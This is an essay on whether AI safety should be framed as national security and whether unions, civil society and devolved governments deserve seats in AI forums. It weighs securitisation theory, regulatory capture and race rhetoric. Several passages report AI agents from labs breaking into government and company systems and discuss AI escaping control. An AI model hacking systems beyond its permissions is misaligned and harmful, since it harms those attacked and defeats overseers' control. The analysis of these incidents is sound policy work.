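# National security framing and the place of unions, civil society and devolved governments in AI safety governance

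## The dispute over frames and seats

Since 2023 governments and companies have set up summits, institutes, task forces and accords to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. People disagree about whether these initiatives should treat the dangers mainly as a national security issue. They also disagree about whether officials, AI companies and scientists should share seats with trade unions, civil society (organised groups outside government and business, such as charities, rights groups and consumer bodies) and, in the UK, the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

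### Three descriptions of the danger

The idea of framing comes from communication research, where Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as picking out some aspects of a situation and making them easier to notice and remember. A frame typically defines a problem, identifies who or what caused it, makes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American news, which presented civil wars abroad as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them for atheistic aggression and made US support for the other side seem the obvious remedy. What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders and journalists debated whether to go to war immediately or try sanctions first, but the debate left out a negotiated settlement between Iraq and Kuwait.

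In the national security frame, AI safety mainly means protecting the state and its people from hostile states, criminals, weapons and dangerous AI systems. The British government openly adopted this frame on 14 February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute tests frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). In its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

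There is disagreement about what the security frame covers. The human rights lawyer Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, defines AI security as protecting AI systems and infrastructure from outside threats and malicious actors. That definition excludes cases where a model slips out of its developers' control with no attacker involved. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, took a wider view in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee ten days after the renaming, warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them (Kyle, 2025). The wider view fits later practice better. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the US Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force formed in October 2026, had commissioned a study covering cybersecurity, biosecurity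 and "model control".

A public-interest frame starts from the people AI affects and typically focuses on rights violations, discrimination and harm to consumers. *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a 2026 paper on "society-centered" governance, reduces it to four questions: who is affected, what harm is tracked, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct it. The paper treats the last two as the ones that give affected people a way to act. A labour frame centres on jobs, surveillance at work and control over how people work. At a press conference covered in Futurism's *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs*, Liz Shuler, president of the American union federation AFL-CIO, said it was reckless to race to advance AI without protections for people, and the car workers' leader Shawn Fain demanded a fair share of the profits for the working class.

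One event can fit all three frames. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) mentions reports that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from American labs had attacked government bodies in Australia, the US and Canada. Under the security frame, these attacks are intrusions, and the remedy is testing and stronger defences. A consumer group would want to know whose records the agents reached and who owes those people an explanation. A union might ask whether the staff who run such systems had any say over the tools, and who now has to watch them.

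The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts wrote, includes risks that fit every frame. As Rachovitsa summarises it, the report covers malicious use, malfunctions (including bias and loss of control) and systemic risks such as disruption to the labour market and threats to privacy. The dispute is therefore largely about which risks to select from a list that experts already share. A government may also address a risk outside the institute whose remit omits it. Kyle wrote that other programmes in the same department were dealing with bias. It is fair to ask whether those programmes have money, staff and access to frontier models comparable to the institute's.

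Observers disagreed about the renaming of the UK and US AI safety institutes. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on AI and society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) objected partly on security grounds, because frontier models have cyber vulnerabilities that can endanger a country that builds them into its defences. When the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce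 Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, instead presented CAISI as having the same core mission under another name.

### The forums and what they can decide

An AI safety forum is any body or meeting where people discuss or decide how to handle risks from advanced AI. Most forums have less power to make decisions than people would expect from their names.

Summits produce declarations and promises. The November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park produced a declaration by 28 governments and a plan for testing new models, according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Institutes do technical work and depend heavily on developers for access to their models. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) says CAISI will make voluntary agreements with companies, run unclassified evaluations and help industry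 write voluntary standards. The statement does not mention any power to stop a release.

A task force reports to whoever appointed it. The Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force has 120 days to send President Trump its findings. An expert panel, such as the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, weighs evidence and leaves the decisions to others. The UN panel has 40 researchers from many disciplines and regions. A standards body writes technical rules that firms may adopt and that laws or contracts can later make compulsory.

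Executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, pledging to accept outside reviews and risk assessments, though El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found no sign that the pledge has legal force. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which the labs would fund and which would coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. It is modeled on the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that the brokers' body works only because a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that the AI version has no such overseer.

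None of these forums passes laws. A seat in one gives its holder a say over the agenda, the tests or the wording of a recommendation. The seat's value depends on how far ministers, legislators and companies act on the result.

### Degrees of seat, and who claims one

A seat is a recognised role in a forum. The weakest kind is being consulted, and the stronger kinds are observing, speaking, membership and a vote. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes a similar scale of eight rungs, based on American programmes for poor neighbourhoods. On the bottom two, "manipulation" and "therapy", officials use meetings to win people over or to correct their attitudes. "Informing", "consultation" and "placation" let people hear and be heard. Placation can include places on a board, but only for a few hand-picked people whom the other members can outvote. Real bargaining power begins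 with "partnership" and grows through "delegated power" to "citizen control".

Arnstein was dismissive of the lower rungs. In New Haven, officials asked some 300 residents to raise their hands for or against each item of a plan they had not helped to draw up, and called this participation in planning. Yet one of Arnstein's own examples shows consultation working. Planners in Denver thought residents needed lessons in shopping because local stores overcharged them. Residents replied that the same stores gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the programme set out to create credit institutions instead. But people on the lower rungs have no assurance that their views will change a plan in this way.

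On this scale, the Super Intelligence Force offers consultation. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reported that it would coordinate the government's engagement with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, while four senior officials lead it. The Canadian campaign AI by All wants more than consultation, and its open letter, *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, calls for permanent civil society representation on the prime minister's council.

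Each claimant says it brings something the others lack.

- Industry has the models, the engineers and the ability to carry out whatever a forum recommends. The US Department of Commerce went as far as to call CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in government.
- Unions offer first-hand knowledge of how AI changes daily tasks, which is what Democratic senators stressed when they asked the Federal Reserve to add workers' voices to a task force. Shuler, in an interview with Mueller, in *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*, also described the labour movement as the only organised force left that could rebalance the scales. Staff inside AI companies may see risks before regulators do, as an opinion piece, the Deccan Herald's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, argues. The same piece puts union membership in America's professional and technical services at 1.3%, so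 unions can speak for few of those staff at present.
- Civil-society groups claim independence. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assigns them independent research, ethical advocacy and public education, and leaves the primary responsibility for regulation with national governments.
- Devolved governments bring their own powers. They run health services and schools, where public bodies use AI, while the UK government keeps national security to itself. The choice of frame therefore bears directly on their claim: the more AI safety looks like defence, the less it looks like their business.

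Groups also need money and expertise to use a seat. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) argues that worker and community groups need resources to engage where the key decisions happen. Arnstein similarly thought that how much influence people had on the placation rung depended on technical help and on how well their community had organised.

### Capture and legitimacy

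Every claimant has interests as well as knowledge, which raises the worry of capture, where a public body comes to serve the interests of those it should oversee. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding test. Regulation must move away from the public interest repeatedly or consistently, and the industry must have intended the shift and worked for it, so a rule that happens to please companies does not qualify. They write mainly about business but add that unions or activists can also capture a regulator, for instance if they value safety more than the public does. They also distinguish weak capture, where regulation still does more good than none, from strong capture, where the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced it wholesale. A forum full of company staff could therefore still be worth having if the capture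 were weak.

Advocates of wider membership usually appeal to legitimacy, meaning people's acceptance of a body's authority. Input legitimacy comes from who takes part. For example, nurses may accept guidance on AI in hospitals because their union helped write it. Process legitimacy comes from how a body decides, as when a panel publishes its evidence, reasons and members' financial interests. Output legitimacy comes from results, such as an institute finding a dangerous flaw that the developer then fixes before release.

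Political scientists define these categories a little differently. In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt and Wood (2019) reserve "input" for citizens' political participation and governments' responsiveness to it, and count openness to civil-society groups as part of the process. Scholars often assume that good results can offset thin participation and vice versa, but Schmidt and Wood hold that good procedure can replace neither, while bad procedure can discredit both. A union's seat might therefore make up for a forum's mediocre results if it counts as input, but not if it counts only as good procedure.

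### Two separate questions

The choice of frame is separate from the choice of who gets a seat, and for every combination there is a real forum that comes close to it. In the table, "closed" means that officials, companies and experts hold the seats and everyone else is at most consulted. "Open" means that other groups take part in person.

| | Closed membership | Open membership |
|---|---|---|
| Security frame | US Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | Bletchley summit, 2023 (in part) |
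| Broader frame | Federal Reserve task force on AI, jobs and productivity, 2026 | UN Global Dialogue on AI, 2026 |

The Federal Reserve's task force shows that a broad subject does not guarantee broad membership. Its topic is work, but its three members are a venture capitalist, a Microsoft executive and an economist at the Anthropic Institute, according to FedScoop's *Democrats stump for labor representation on Fed's AI task force*. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, defended them as among the smartest people he knew and said that they would only advise, which is an appeal to output. Similarly, the Los Angeles Times column *Unions square off against AI — and Newsom — in push for regulations* (2026) describes a dispute about automation and jobs in which the head of California's labour federation accused Governor Gavin Newsom of leaving unions out of talks on AI rules. By contrast, the UN dialogue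 brought governments, scientists and civil-society organisations to Geneva, according to Finlay's *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026).

The top right-hand cell fits least well. Civil-society groups attended Bletchley, where participants treated misuse and loss of control as especially pressing but also discussed disinformation and inequality. Still, the security frame does not rule out putting a hospital union on a panel about cyberattacks on hospitals. Secrecy is the practical obstacle, but not all the work is secret. The evaluations that CAISI leads, for example, are unclassified. A frame may well affect who is invited, since intelligence officials look like the natural people to ask about weapons, but evidence is needed to establish how strongly.

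### What each kind of evidence can show

Readers can learn from arguments what follows from which premises and where two sides disagree, but not how often a feared outcome occurs. A quoted prediction can be mistaken for evidence that the outcome happened. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney predicted in a letter that America's new railroad commission would come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have cited the letter as proof of regulatory capture ever since, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that Olney expected capture.

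Attendance lists and charters show who took part, but not whether anyone listened to the participants. Comparing policy before and after a change of frame comes closer to measuring effects, but governments, budgets and AI models also change over the same months. Case studies can trace the steps from a campaign to a decision, but people tend to write them about striking successes.

The best-known experiment on framing, which Entman retells, isolated the effect of wording. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When the researchers described one option as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble. When they described the same option as the certain death of 400, 22% chose it. This is strong evidence that wording affects choices, though answering one question about an imaginary disease is quite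 different from running a ministry.

Polls measure what people support under a particular wording and set of options. Entman cites survey research in which a majority backed the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Answers also depend on which options people know about. Surveys in poor neighbourhoods kept finding that mothers most wanted play areas for small children, but Arnstein noted that most of them did not know free health insurance was an option.

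Fields older than AI can provide evidence that an arrangement has worked for decades, but how much of it applies to AI depends on how similar the fields are. Finlay cites aviation as an example, where governments founded a common UN agency in 1944 and accident rates fell dramatically over the following decades. Finlay also observes that AI policymakers still lack verified measurements and agreed technical standards. Crashes are also much easier to count than most of the AI harms in dispute.

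## The arguments for and against a national security frame

People favour the national security frame for several independent reasons, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest. Some think AI's worst harms are security harms. Others want the state to guard the technology, value the speed and funding of security agencies, or expect the frame to win over politicians who dislike regulation.

### The case for the frame

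The argument from severity is that the worst things AI could do are things that soldiers, spies and police already try to prevent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) names three such threats: rival states that gain overwhelming military power, terrorists who use AI to make bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. It argues that comparing AI to electricity or the printing press hides the danger, and prefers a comparison with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which have peaceful uses but can also kill on a huge scale. It therefore proposes that states threaten to sabotage any rival's reckless bid for superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks), track AI chips much as they track uranium, and build up their own chip factories and armed forces.

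Peter Kyle made a more modest version of the argument in a February 2025 written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025). He wrote that Britain could not enjoy the prosperity it hoped for from AI without reducing the risks, and that the renamed institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Home Office.

The argument depends on two premises: that these risks are graver than the others, and that security bodies are the right ones to handle them. Many people in the field accept the first. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a survey in which 40% of national security experts saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with 10 million or more deaths by 2050. The full report, *AI and the Future of National Security*, gives the sample as 111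 people. The Future of Life Institute, which wants governments to treat AI as a core national security priority, supported the survey.

The second premise does not follow from the first. Pandemics can kill more people than most wars, yet health ministries usually lead the response. The word "security" often implies an attacker, as the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out, but a model may also escape control because its developers trained it badly. An agency used to hunting adversaries may not be the best at finding that kind of fault. The frame can also cover harms that seem far from defence. Hendrycks and colleagues include disruption from rapid automation, but they classify it under political stability, which treats unemployment more as a threat to order than as a loss to the people out of work.

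A second argument is about state capacity and secrecy. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, predicted that the US government would run some form of superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reasoned that superintelligence would be a decisive weapon and that private companies could not keep it from Chinese spies. He argued that only the state could vet and monitor the researchers, move them to secure sites and physically protect the data centres, and that an unelected chief executive should not command such a weapon. He thought the project might resemble the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing more than nationalisation. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) went further on espionage, asserting that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated all of America's leading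 labs. Outsiders can hardly check this claim, because most of the evidence would be secret.

Compulsion is a separate issue from secrecy, because a government can force a company to submit its products to testing through a civilian regulator, as it does with medicines. The need for compulsion is therefore a reason for the state to act, but it gives little reason to prefer one part of the state over another. The national security frame has also not produced compulsion so far. Kyle's statement describes tests that depend on partnerships with the companies. According to MeriTalk, US Senator Mark Warner complained that nobody knew whether the head of the new Super Intelligence Force would have any authority to review the most advanced models.

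The need for secrecy is a better argument for involving security agencies, since few civilian regulators can catch foreign spies. But Leicht warns in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that a government that classifies what AI can do could dismiss outside experts as uninformed and make decisions about risk without public scrutiny. Leicht also thinks the change would be nearly irreversible, because companies would build their businesses on defence contracts and the Pentagon would defend its new budget.

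Another argument for the national security frame is that it offers speed and resources. Aschenbrenner accepted that ordinary regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but he expected a year in which the situation would change every week and officials would have to make life-or-death choices on ambiguous data, much as they do in a war. Kyle argued that the institute can draw on expertise that defence and cyber agencies already have.

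Aschenbrenner's historical examples give this argument mixed support. His example of fast government action is the spring of 2020, when Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP within weeks, but that was mostly a response to a public health and economic emergency. His example of a security project is the atomic bomb, which had a poor early record. Enrico Fermi waited months for about $6,000 in research funding, and Leo Szilard believed that slow officials had delayed the project by at least a year. Respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology survey also complained that senior officials lacked technical expertise and depended on industry for information. If they are right, agencies with plenty of cleared staff may still have too few people who can evaluate a frontier model. Aschenbrenner was confident that startups would do worse than a government project, but not that the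 government project would be competent.

The last argument is political. Leicht opposes rapid securitisation but explains that safety advocates might want it because Republicans, who have little appetite for regulating a commercial technology, might be willing to make a strategic military asset safer. Established AI companies could also use security requirements to keep out newcomers, and defence contractors could win business. Wang's company, Scale AI, had recently won a major defence contract when *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. Such motives do not make someone wrong, but they are a reason to look at results. In October 2026 President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). But MeriTalk reported that Trump still rejected wider regulation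 and said the existing courts could deal with anything bad. The top of the US government has therefore adopted the security frame without wider regulation.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

The standard account of securitisation comes from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, members of what scholars call the Copenhagen School. They start from the idea that some statements are also acts. A person who says "I do" at a wedding changes their legal status, and a minister who declares something a security threat changes what the government may do about it. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out how the process works:

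1. A speaker with authority, such as a minister or a military leader, takes up the issue.
2. The speaker claims that something with a right to survive, usually the state, faces a threat to its existence and that the threat calls for emergency measures.
3. An audience accepts the claim. The audience may be the public or other members of the elite. Until it agrees, there is only a "securitising move".
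4. Acceptance makes it legitimate to use measures that break the ordinary rules of politics.

Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do. Governments handle accidents through ordinary policy, but since 2001 they have used the terrorist threat to justify wars, mass surveillance and limits on civil rights.

The theory can be applied whether or not a threat is real, but its founders were wary of securitisation. Wæver argued in his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization* that the state claims a special right when it uses the word "security", and that those in power can use the label to take control of an issue. Some critics reply that certain problems, such as climate change, are so dire that governments should securitise them to mobilise enough resources. Supporters of the security frame for AI make much the same argument.

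The 1998 book is ambiguous about the last step. In *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, Floyd (2016) found that one passage makes emergency action part of the definition while another requires "only that the existential threat has to be argued". Under Floyd's alternative test, someone must identify a threat that justifies a response, they or people under their instruction must then change what they do, and they must give the threat as the reason. The test does not require audience approval or a threat to anything's existence.

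### Does AI policy fit?

AI has no shortage of authoritative speakers. Kyle was a cabinet minister, and Clayton oversees America's intelligence agencies.

The claimed threat is less clear. Kyle's list includes fraud, which does great harm but does not threaten the survival of the British state. Clayton mainly fears that a rival will get ahead. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Claims that AI itself is dangerous have met more resistance. After OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about loss of control and called for slower development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the call. Trump blamed "negative forces" for such concerns and has repeatedly called warnings about AI a hoax, according to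 the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. In Copenhagen terms, Amodei made a securitising move, and Trump, the most important member of the audience, rejected it.

Other audiences were more receptive. In the Institute for Security and Technology survey, 61% of the experts thought an AI catastrophe was already likely enough to make them question the push for American leadership. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) proposes that audiences differ because people resist abstract stories about a technology's dangers when they have direct experience of it, but have no such experience to weigh against those stories when the technology is remote. By that reasoning, officials will find it easier to securitise superintelligence than the software people use at work. The paper counts visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as a successful securitisation.

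Britain and the US have mostly not used emergency measures. In Britain, the shift to a security frame brought a new name, a team on criminal misuse and closer work with security agencies, all within ordinary government. In the US, the companies' commitments are voluntary, although Trump called them "morally binding". Townhall describes a US task force that will review how agencies learn of AI failures and recommend improvements, including ones agencies can make under their existing powers.

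Policy texts suggest the same thing. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps which terms appear within 15 words of each other in official AI documents from the EU, the US and China between 2023 and 2025. It argues that each government turned talk of threats into its own kind of routine administration. In the EU texts, "safety" appeared near "health", and the most influential terms concerned certification and paperwork. In the Chinese texts, the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability". The US texts tied safety to robustness and reliability, and their most influential terms were education, employment, finance, justice and health, none of which are military terms. Word counts cannot show what officials do, however, and the US documents include an executive order by President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025,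 so they partly describe an approach the US has since dropped.

On a strict reading of the 1998 book, governments have mostly not securitised AI safety. The British renaming does count as securitisation under Floyd's test, because Kyle named the threats, changed the institute and cited the threats as his reason. Floyd also counts it as exceptional when a liberal democracy uses its existing security apparatus on a new issue, which fits Clayton's appointment well. These changes look more like a transfer of responsibility than a suspension of the rules. Legislators can still reverse a transfer by ordinary means, though secrecy and contracts may eventually make it as hard to undo as Leicht fears.

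### Race rhetoric as a reason not to regulate

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues against what it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. When officials and companies describe AI as a contest with a dangerous rival, each month gained seems to matter more to national security than any risk that oversight would remove, and regulation starts to look unpatriotic. Because the rival's officials reason the same way, both countries remove their safeguards and end up less safe.

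Abiri gives many examples of the rhetoric. In 2025, OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation after supporters said the US would otherwise lose to China, though the measure never became law. In September 2026, the vice president was still praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

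Abiri accepts that AI poses real security problems and asks whether deregulation would solve them. That would require three things to be true.

- **Leads last.** Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- **Rules slow innovation a lot.** Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and points to environmental standards, which did not kill the car industry.
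- **Racing without safeguards makes a country safer overall.** Abiri replies that it makes disinformation and cyberattacks easier in the near term, spreads the ability to build bioweapons in the medium term, and in the long term leads countries to deploy systems they cannot control.

The reply about overall safety seems to me the strongest of these, because a terrorist who gets help from an American model can kill Americans no matter which country is ahead in AI.

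The reply about leads is weaker, because Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of months could decide a war. Showing that leads last only months therefore does not refute the case for racing. The evidence on innovation comes largely from pollution control, and a delay of a few months matters more to an AI company whose models go out of date within a year than to a car maker.

Defenders of the security frame can answer that it also supports binding rules. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to enforce export controls on chips. Of the 42 experts who answered the cybersecurity part of the Institute for Security and Technology survey, 93% favoured mandatory regulation. Senator Warner cited AI's national security risks as his reason for criticising the Trump administration's resistance to safeguards. None of this contradicts Abiri, who also argues that security requires stronger regulation and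 disputes the inference from rivalry to deregulation. It is also hard to tell how much the rhetoric affects policy. A government that already dislikes regulation may cite China because it is a convenient reason, and would otherwise have found another.

### Security use and safety thresholds

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that arms-race thinking lowers the standard of safety people accept. They define a risk threshold as the level of risk above which someone must act. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the formal analysis of nuclear risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of everyday life. He also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure the risk and society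 should decide how much of it to accept.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have taken over that decision. Governments have not agreed on thresholds for AI, so companies and AI safety organisations set their own. They cite competition with China to justify using AI in defence before it meets established engineering standards. Unreliable models then enter military systems and critical infrastructure, where adversaries can exploit them, and this makes the country less secure. Civilians are affected too, because military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones.

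The paper argues from history and engineering practice and does not measure how far thresholds have fallen. It also mainly concerns military use of AI, not the testing of models for dangerous capabilities at an institute like Britain's. The paper treats existential risk as speculative, but a more limited loss of control has become harder to dismiss since AI agents broke into other companies' systems.

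But Starr's thresholds date from the nuclear arms race, so intense rivalry and demanding safety standards can coexist. Not all security professionals have a high tolerance for risk, either. In the Institute for Security and Technology survey, 89% said AI should not autonomously control nuclear command systems. Khlaaf and Myers West have a stronger argument about who decides, because a panel of generals could set a strict threshold and still leave the public out of the choice.

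### The race version and the shared-danger version

Both criticisms apply much more strongly to the race version of the security frame than to the shared-danger version. The race version holds that the nation is in danger because a rival may build superintelligence first, so the natural remedies are speed and secrecy. Clayton's remarks are a clear example. The shared-danger version sees a threat to everyone from AI that escapes control or falls into the wrong hands, which naturally calls for testing, restraint and agreements between rivals. Amodei's call for slower development is an example of this version.

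*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, bases a similar distinction on work by the political scientist Nathan Sears. Sears studied ten attempts to treat an issue, such as nuclear weapons, the ozone hole or climate change, as a threat to all humanity. The attempts tended to fail when the great powers put national survival first, as when they abandoned early plans for international control of atomic energy. Those on the ozone hole, biological weapons and nuclear proliferation at least partly succeeded. The essay classes Aschenbrenner's framing as clearly national, noting that *Situational Awareness* mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times.

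The pattern is suggestive, but ten cases cannot show that the framing caused the failures. Bitter rivalry could produce both nationalist language and failed cooperation. The two versions also overlap in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that all states share the danger of any one state losing control, yet they rely on threats of sabotage to prevent it. Kyle wanted the democratic world to keep its lead in AI and also wanted Britain to test models from every country. The great powers had selfish reasons to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so national interest sometimes pushes governments towards restraint.

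### What evidence could settle

Some of the disagreement is about values. No study can establish how much risk of catastrophe a country should accept to stay ahead in AI, whether a government should put its own citizens before everyone else, or who has the right to decide. Evidence could make other premises in the arguments more or less believable.

| Premise | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
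| Security agencies protect and test AI better than civilian bodies | Thefts, leaks and dangerous flaws found under each arrangement |
| The frame wins support for safety rules | Votes and laws after sponsors recast a proposal in security terms, compared with similar proposals they left alone |
| A lead in AI lasts long enough to matter | How quickly rivals match new capabilities, and whether they gain militarily from short leads |
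| Safety rules seriously slow developers | Research output and release dates before and after rules take effect, compared with places that have no such rules |
| Security use lowers safety thresholds | Failure rates and exemptions that defence buyers accept for AI, compared with those for older systems |
| Race talk makes cooperation harder | Experiments that vary the description of a rival, and the record of agreements during periods of rivalry |

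Records of thefts and military failures are often secret, and the security agencies that hold them have a stake in how their own performance is judged. Legislators or auditors with security clearance may be the only outsiders who can compare that performance with what the agencies promised.

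## The arguments for and against seats for unions, civil society and devolved governments

A government has to decide who sits in its forums however it frames AI safety, but the framing can narrow what outsiders can discuss. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) wants the public to set priorities for AI while experts handle matters "beyond public view", such as national security. Under this scheme, the public would have nothing to decide about AI safety if a government treated all of it as national security.

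### The people a decision affects

The affected-interests principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to Roman law and its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion available. *The Right to AI* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI systems that influence who gets a loan or a university place. It concludes that citizens should be able to deliberate on how such systems use data, what goals they serve and how people can seek redress.

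The standard difficulty with giving seats to those AI affects is that it affects nearly everyone. A Latin American friend of Dahl's suggested, half seriously, that people in Latin America should vote in US elections because the results affected them so much. On the same grounds, a farmer in Kenya could claim a seat on a British board that tests a model sold worldwide.

Attempts to narrow the all-affected principle all have drawbacks. A forum could count only vital interests such as health, livelihood or liberty, but then someone has to decide which interests are vital. It could give people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them, though Dahl worried that heavier taxpayers would then deserve more of a voice. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* adds that the principle can exclude people as well as include them. A rival principle gives a say only to those who must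 obey a decision. For a rule on testing frontier models, that would favour the AI companies, because the rule binds them.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, objects that broad participation duplicates structures democracies already have, and would rather make existing administration more democratic. British voters elect the government that runs the AI Security Institute, but an election every few years gives them little control over which tests the institute runs.

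Fung and Gray describe a more modest use of the principle, as a warning sign. When a decision damages the important interests of people who have no influence over it, someone should find out why they have none. This gives a government reason to ask why nurses had no say over AI in hospitals, but it does not entitle nurses to any particular seat.

### What workers and communities know

The TUC (2026), the federation of British trade unions, argues that workers are well placed to judge whether a new tool helps and to flag its errors. Patra and Upreti, in *Society bears AI risks. It must have a say in AI governance*, make the same case for users and communities, who may notice what developers overlook, such as bias against a language group or a local custom. A nurse who checks AI-written notes every day may find that the model confuses certain drugs, an error its developers didn't think to test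 for.

How useful workers' knowledge is depends on the forum's task. A nurse probably cannot tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, but a hospital's IT staff may know how long the wards can function without patient records. A board needs to know that to judge how much harm an AI-run cyberattack could do. Workers therefore have most to offer on how people use AI and what happens when it fails, and least on what a model can do in the laboratory.

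An institute could also get this knowledge from interviews, without giving anyone a seat, but interviewers ask about what they already suspect. A board member can raise a problem nobody else had considered, as residents in Denver did when they told planners why they needed the shops that overcharged them.

### A counterweight to industry

Regulators often get better results by cooperating with companies than by treating them as suspects, but the close relationships this requires also make capture easier. The usual protections are to limit officials' discretion, rotate staff and have each agency cover several industries. In *Tripartism*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite point out that these protections also discourage cooperation. They propose giving public interest groups power in the regulatory process, so that officials can stay close to companies while a third party watches both. In *Responsive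 regulation*, Braithwaite expects "money power" to capture and corrupt regulation if there is no third party. The argument applies well to AI institutes, because an institute that depends on voluntary access to models cannot keep its distance from the companies that own them.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. People from the technology industry dominated the hearings, and participants used their accounts of AI's past and future to argue for some forms of governance and against others. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from civil society cited 2.3 times as many sources as those from businesses.

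That suggests outsiders can supply evidence as well as opinions. But a count of citations does not measure their quality, and a company's most useful knowledge about its own models may be unpublished. Supplying evidence also does not guarantee influence. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Supporters of wider membership can use this to argue for seats as well as the chance to comment.

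*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* criticises Ayres and Braithwaite for underestimating how interest groups exert influence, and doubts that giving such groups powers would serve the general welfare. A third party can act as a check on a company only where their interests differ. A union and an AI company will probably disagree about automating call centres, but a construction union may want a new data centre as much as the company does.

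### Acceptance and enforcement

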